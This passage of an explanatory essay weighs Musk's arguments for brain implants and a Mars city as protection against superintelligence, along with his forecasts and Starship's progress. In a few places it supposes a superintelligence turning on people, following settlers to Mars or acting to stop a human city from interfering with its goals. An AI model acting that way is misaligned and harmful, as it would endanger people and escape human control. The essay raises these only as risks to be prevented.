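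Musk's forecast about video games is easier to believe because it concerns delay, not the amount of information. Fortune (2024) reports that in August 2024 he said someone with an implant would beat a professional gamer within a year or two because of faster reactions. A signal takes time to travel from the brain to the hand, and an implant could avoid that delay. The two-year period ended in August 2026. Silverman's account of Neuralink's progress that November describes people with paralysis typing and controlling computers, but mentions no win over a professional gamer.

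### Making AI safer

Musk claimed that a faster link would protect people from superintelligence. He told Urban that the more separate people are from AI, "the more likely it is to turn on us". With a fast enough connection, AI would become a third layer of the mind. The first layer is the limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and desire, and the second is the cortex, which plans and reasons. Musk told Fridman that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but works mostly to satisfy it. He thought AI might serve people in the same way, with humans supplying the "source of will".

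Musk also wanted to prevent a small group from monopolising AI. He reasoned that if everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, billions of people would share the power of AI. He told Urban that a planet where everybody is Superman is safer than one with a single Superman who has "the personality of Hitler".

The comparison with the cortex leaves out that the cortex and the limbic system work together because they evolved in one body and neither survives without the other. An AI running in a data centre would not die with its user, and a faster connection would not change its goals. The connection might even make matters worse, because an implant that could also send signals into the brain would give a hostile system or a hacker a new way to influence people. Giving implants to many people might not spread power either. Urban describes the AI layer as a customised system in the cloud,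 so whoever ran the cloud could have power over every user. Musk raised the same worry with Döpfner when he asked who controls AI.

Speed is also a problem for the argument, by Musk's own figures. He told Fridman that an AI able to communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second would find dealing with a person "like talking to a tree". A terabit is a million megabits, so even if implants reached the one megabit per second he hoped for, a person would need more than 11 days to send what the AI could send in a second. Companies in a hurry would have good reason to let their AI act without waiting. Urban raised a version of this objection in 2017, noting that computers would still think much faster than people. Musk conceded that a faster link would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

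Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, objects to the whole approach. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He wants developers to build systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask them and to accept being switched off. This would not require stopping AI, which Musk told The Economist in 2026 nobody can do. Nobody has shown that Russell's approach will work for a superintelligence, but it at least addresses the AI's goals and, if it worked, would protect people without implants.

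The philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a person would survive merging with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that nobody knows whether microchips can support conscious experience. If they can't, using them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would diminish or end it. Even if they can, someone who replaced or altered enough of their mind might cease to exist and leave a different being in their place. Her objection applies to the AI layer Musk described to Urban, which he said is "you", but not to Arbaugh's implant, which reads signals and doesn't replace any of his brain. An AI could feel like part of someone without being part of them, and that feeling might make them less likely to question its advice.

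Some of what Musk wants may not need an implant. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a background. Similarly, an AI that knows a person's aims can do hours of work from one line of instructions. The person's main difficulty is then judging whether the work is right, which depends on how fast they can understand it. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister's figures, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that comprehension suffers above that speed. An implant would not obviously raise that limit. Better summaries and automatic checks might help more, if people can trust them.

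The plan also depends on timing. Musk told Urban that people should not develop superintelligence "too far" before they could merge with it. He expected healthy people to be able to use implants in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* said at the time that it was "not going to happen". The active and planned trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are all for people with paralysis, impaired speech or impaired vision. In 2024 Musk said that implants for healthy people should wait until thousands of patients had used them for years at minimal risk. With just over 30 recipients by late 2026, Neuralink is unlikely to meet that condition before 2031, roughly when Musk now expects AI to exceed the sum of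 human intelligence.

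## Would a city on Mars protect humanity, and what became of the dates Musk gave?

Musk gave Döpfner two reasons for going to Mars. He was optimistic about the future on Earth but wanted a self-sustaining Martian city as "life insurance for life as a whole", Fox News reports. He also said people need something to look forward to. "When you wake up in the morning, it can't just be about problems," he said, according to EEDesignIt, and he thought a base on the Moon and a city on Mars would make the future exciting.

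People might find a small Mars base that depends on supplies from Earth exciting enough to want one, whatever the odds of a disaster. Protecting humanity from extinction would take much more, and Musk has since explained why he thinks it is urgent. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said people should assume that life and consciousness are extremely rare and that "it might only be us", as Rogelberg reported in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (2026). If he is right, human extinction would be an even greater loss, but that is a reason to value anything that prevents it, including measures far cheaper than a city on Mars.

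### What the insurance would cover

A Martian city would protect humanity only once it could survive without Earth. Until then, a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would also kill the settlers when their supplies ran out. They would need machines to breathe, and they would have to make pumps, medicines and computer chips from local materials. No country makes everything that goes into the most advanced chips. For a sense of the scale, Musk planned for as many as a million people on Mars in a 2017 paper, according to Fox News.

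Even a self-sufficient city on Mars would help only against dangers confined to one planet, such as an asteroid hitting Earth. It would not help against a common-cause risk, meaning a danger that could destroy settlements on both planets at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that over some period one-planet dangers have a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and common-cause risks also have a 5% chance of causing extinction. Without Mars, humanity's chance of escaping both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the risk of extinction is 9.75%. With a self-sufficient Martian city that has a 20% chance of failing for reasons of its own, the chance that a one-planet danger kills everyone on Earth and the city also fails is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The total risk of extinction falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or 5.95%.

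The common-cause risk stays at 5% however well the settlers build, so the gain depends heavily on the mix of dangers. If one-planet dangers carried a 1% risk and common-cause dangers 9%, the same city would reduce the total risk only from 9.91% to 9.18%.

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives rough odds of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord puts the combined risk from natural dangers, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and AI with the wrong goals 1 in 10. Natural dangers, nuclear war and climate change are the ones that most clearly stay on one planet, and by his estimates they add up to only about 1 in 500.

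Engineered pandemics are a better argument for Mars. A flight lasting six months or more would act as a quarantine, because most infected travellers would fall ill before they arrived. If the quarantine always worked, a city with an 80% chance of surviving would cut Ord's estimate of the pandemic risk by about 2.7 percentage points. It could fail, though, if an attacker sent the disease to Mars on purpose.

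Shelters on Earth could provide some of this protection sooner. Even after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity, so it would be easier to live on than Mars. One advantage of a city is that its residents have a daily reason to keep it working, while governments could easily neglect a bunker that nobody had needed for 50 years.

### Would AI follow people to Mars?

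Several years before the Berlin interview, Musk argued with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind about whether settling Mars would protect humanity. Maureen Dowd describes the exchange, which took place in the canteen of SpaceX's rocket factory near Los Angeles, in *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (Vanity Fair, 2017). Musk said he was working on the most important project in the world, the settlement of other planets. Hassabis replied that his own project, superintelligence, was the most important. Musk said one reason to settle Mars was that people would need somewhere to go if AI turned on them. Hassabis answered that AI would follow them there.

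Ord agrees with Hassabis on this point. He accepts that spreading to more planets would make humanity safer if disasters struck each one independently. But many risks, such as war and disease, are partly linked between planets, and he thinks the risk from AI with the wrong goals is almost completely linked. So he thinks settling other planets would help but would be far from enough, and he wants people to work on the dangers directly.

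A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so distance would do little to keep out a hostile program. The settlers would be unusually vulnerable to one because computers would control their air, water and power. A superintelligence with an open-ended goal, the kind Musk feared, would also have a reason to stop a surviving human city from interfering with it.

Musk told Dowd that there were scenarios in which AI would not follow people to Mars. Some are easy to imagine, such as a government using AI to fight a nuclear war or a terrorist group using it to design a virus. A Martian city could survive either, so it could help with some of the harm that people do with AI, but it would do little against the superintelligence that Musk called more dangerous than a nuclear bomb.

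In February 2026, Musk said that a city on Mars could take more than 20 years to build, according to *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. He also expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence by about 2031. If both forecasts were right, the city could only start protecting humanity about 15 years after the danger from AI arrived.

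SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is also taking AI into space. It needs its giant Starship rocket to launch satellites that will serve as data centres, as Foust reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026). These satellites are meant for Earth orbit and don't threaten Mars, but a company that builds both AI systems and the settlement's transport is unlikely to keep the two separate.

### Could settling space add to the danger?

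Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement would make extinction more likely. Anyone who learned to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Settlements would develop their own interests and governments, their inhabitants might eventually become different species, and there would be no common authority to prevent a war between them. Deudney adds that rockets have already made the world more dangerous by carrying nuclear warheads. He would give up on colonies for the foreseeable future and use space to make Earth safer, for example by monitoring the environment and verifying arms control.

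In the illustrative example, Deudney's argument would mean that settlement raises the common-cause risk above 5%. If it rose to about 8.8%, the whole benefit of the Martian city would be gone. Nobody can estimate the increase with any confidence, but in this example it would not have to be enormous to cancel the benefit.

Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics, makes a more political objection. In a 2025 article that Rogelberg quotes, she argues that technology leaders see only two possible futures, limitless prosperity or collapse, and use the threat of collapse to justify "technological escalation at any cost". Her objection is a good warning about how people might use the insurance argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. It also fits Musk's second reason poorly, since he told Döpfner that he was optimistic about Earth.

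Supporters of settlement have a reasonable reply to both Ord and Deudney. Insurance is most useful against dangers that nobody has thought of, and some of those will affect only one planet. Diverting an asteroid takes years, so other governments would have time to notice and respond. For generations, a Martian city would also depend too heavily on Earth to start a war with it.

However, that last point weakens the case for insurance, because a city that depends on Earth cannot outlive it. The protection and the danger Deudney describes would both grow as the city became independent. The reply best supports starting a settlement early while governments agree on rules for it, and it gives no reason to spend less on preventing disasters on Earth.

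### Population collapse

Musk had named population collapse as a concern alongside AGI. According to Sawant, he feared that low birth rates would raise the average age until "the youth are de-facto enslaved, taking care of the old population".

Countries such as Japan and Italy already face this burden, but it is a very different kind of problem from AGI. Women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep a population steady. If they had 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the population would halve roughly every 60 years, so governments and families would have generations to respond. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would grow until the 2080s, reaching about 10.3 billion.

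Musk's other forecasts also make ageing look like a smaller problem. Rogelberg reports that at Davos in 2026 he predicted robots would outnumber people and look after children and elderly parents. If that happens, the young will have far less of the work he described to do. Ageing would then be most serious if AI falls short of his expectations, while AGI would be most serious if AI meets them.

Mars would not solve the problem either. A self-sustaining city needs enough children to replace its population, and nobody knows whether pregnancy and childhood would go normally in gravity 38% as strong as Earth's. Birth rates have fallen in most rich societies, and children could be particularly expensive in a city where every extra person needs manufactured air.

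### What became of the dates

The launch windows behind Musk's Mars dates depend on the orbits of Earth and Mars. Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth overtakes Mars about every 780 days, or 26 months. The route that uses the least fuel is half an ellipse, touching Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's at the other, and it takes eight or nine months. A ship has to leave at the right time so that it and Mars reach the far end together. Leaving at other times takes much more fuel.

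A launch window to Mars had opened in the summer of 2020, so Musk counted forward to 2022, 2024 and 2026. He wanted to send an uncrewed ship in 2022. He thought people might go in 2024 "if we get lucky", and he was "highly confident" about 2026. Fox News notes that two months earlier, in October, he had said SpaceX's first mission to Mars could happen by 2024 and had called that "only a guess". His date for sending people was an old one, but he was more optimistic about the uncrewed flight in Berlin than he had been in October.

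At the time of the interview, SpaceX's Starship prototypes had flown no higher than about 150 metres, according to Wall (2020) in *SpaceX's 1st crewed Mars mission could launch as early as 2024*. The next prototype, meant to reach 15 kilometres, exploded on landing eight days after the ceremony. SpaceX first launched the full rocket in spring 2023, according to Kluger (2026) in *A SpaceX Starship Rocket Officially Reached Orbit. Why That's So Significant*. By then the 2022 launch window for Mars had closed, and Starship had still not reached orbit when the 2024 window came.

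The six years Musk gave ended on 1 December 2026 with nobody on Mars or on the way there. The latest launch window opened in November and lasts about a month, according to Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026), but those five ships did not launch. NASA's two small ESCAPADE probes were due to set off for Mars in November, having reached space a year earlier on a rocket built by Jeff Bezos's company, Blue Origin.

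Musk also missed the date for his own first trip to orbit. He had expected to go "possibly in two or three years" and still has not gone. SpaceX took four private passengers into orbit in September 2021, so technology was not the obstacle. He seems to have had other priorities, and when Döpfner asked about the trip, he quickly turned to Mars. He told Döpfner that he wanted to die on Mars, "just not on impact", and repeated the joke at Davos in 2026.

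### How far Starship has come

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. One of the ship's six engines shut down on the way up, and SpaceX's commentator told viewers that the ship would not go into orbit, Foust reports. About ten minutes later the controllers decided to continue, and the ship released 26 Starlink internet satellites. SpaceX then ended the mission after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

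The next flight went better. The ship took off on 13 November, spent about 22 hours in space and returned to Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, the lower part of the rocket, but its engines stopped too early on the way back and it came down in the Gulf of Mexico, as Greenwood reports in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026).

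SpaceX has not yet reflown a recovered ship, though Musk expects it to by early 2027. It must also refuel one in orbit, because Starship burns most of its fuel getting into space and can't go further until tanker flights fill it up. No rocket has ever done this, and a trip to the Moon will take 22 refuellings, according to Werner (2026), in *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*. That number may be too precise, since Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, describes the number of refuelling flights as unknown and says they would take place in two different orbits.

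A one-way flight to Mars might need fewer tankers than a Moon landing, because a ship can use the Martian atmosphere to slow down but has to use its engines to land on the Moon. But the heaviest craft that have landed on Mars weighed about a tonne, and Starship weighs more than a hundred. A crew would also have to wait more than a year for a window to return, and SpaceX plans to make the fuel for the journey home on Mars. Jones (2026) writes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that Starship has "major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

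Delays are common in spaceflight. In 2020 NASA hoped to return to the Moon in 2024, and it has not landed anyone there yet either. Going from 150-metre hops to orbit in six years is a considerable achievement, but it is well short of what Musk was highly confident would happen.

Musk announced in February 2026 that SpaceX now plans to go to the Moon before Mars, saying that a lunar city could take less than 10 years, Коммерсантъ reports. He expects the lunar city to be self-sufficient, according to *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. It could protect people from some disasters on Earth sooner than a Martian city. But the Moon is only a few days away, so a disease or an enemy could reach it much more easily than Mars.

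Musk's dates for Mars kept moving even after this change. In early July 2026 he aimed to send the first cargo to the Moon and Mars by the end of the year and people to Mars within five years, TMTPost reports. Later that month he said people could go in five to seven years, according to iXBT's *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе* (2026), about the same wait he had predicted in Berlin. In December he told the podcaster Tim Pool that he hoped Starship would land on Mars in five to six years, and said the first landing would have no crew, for safety. That would fit a departure in early 2031. If SpaceX waits for that landing to succeed before sending people, the earliest they could leave is the next window, in 2033.
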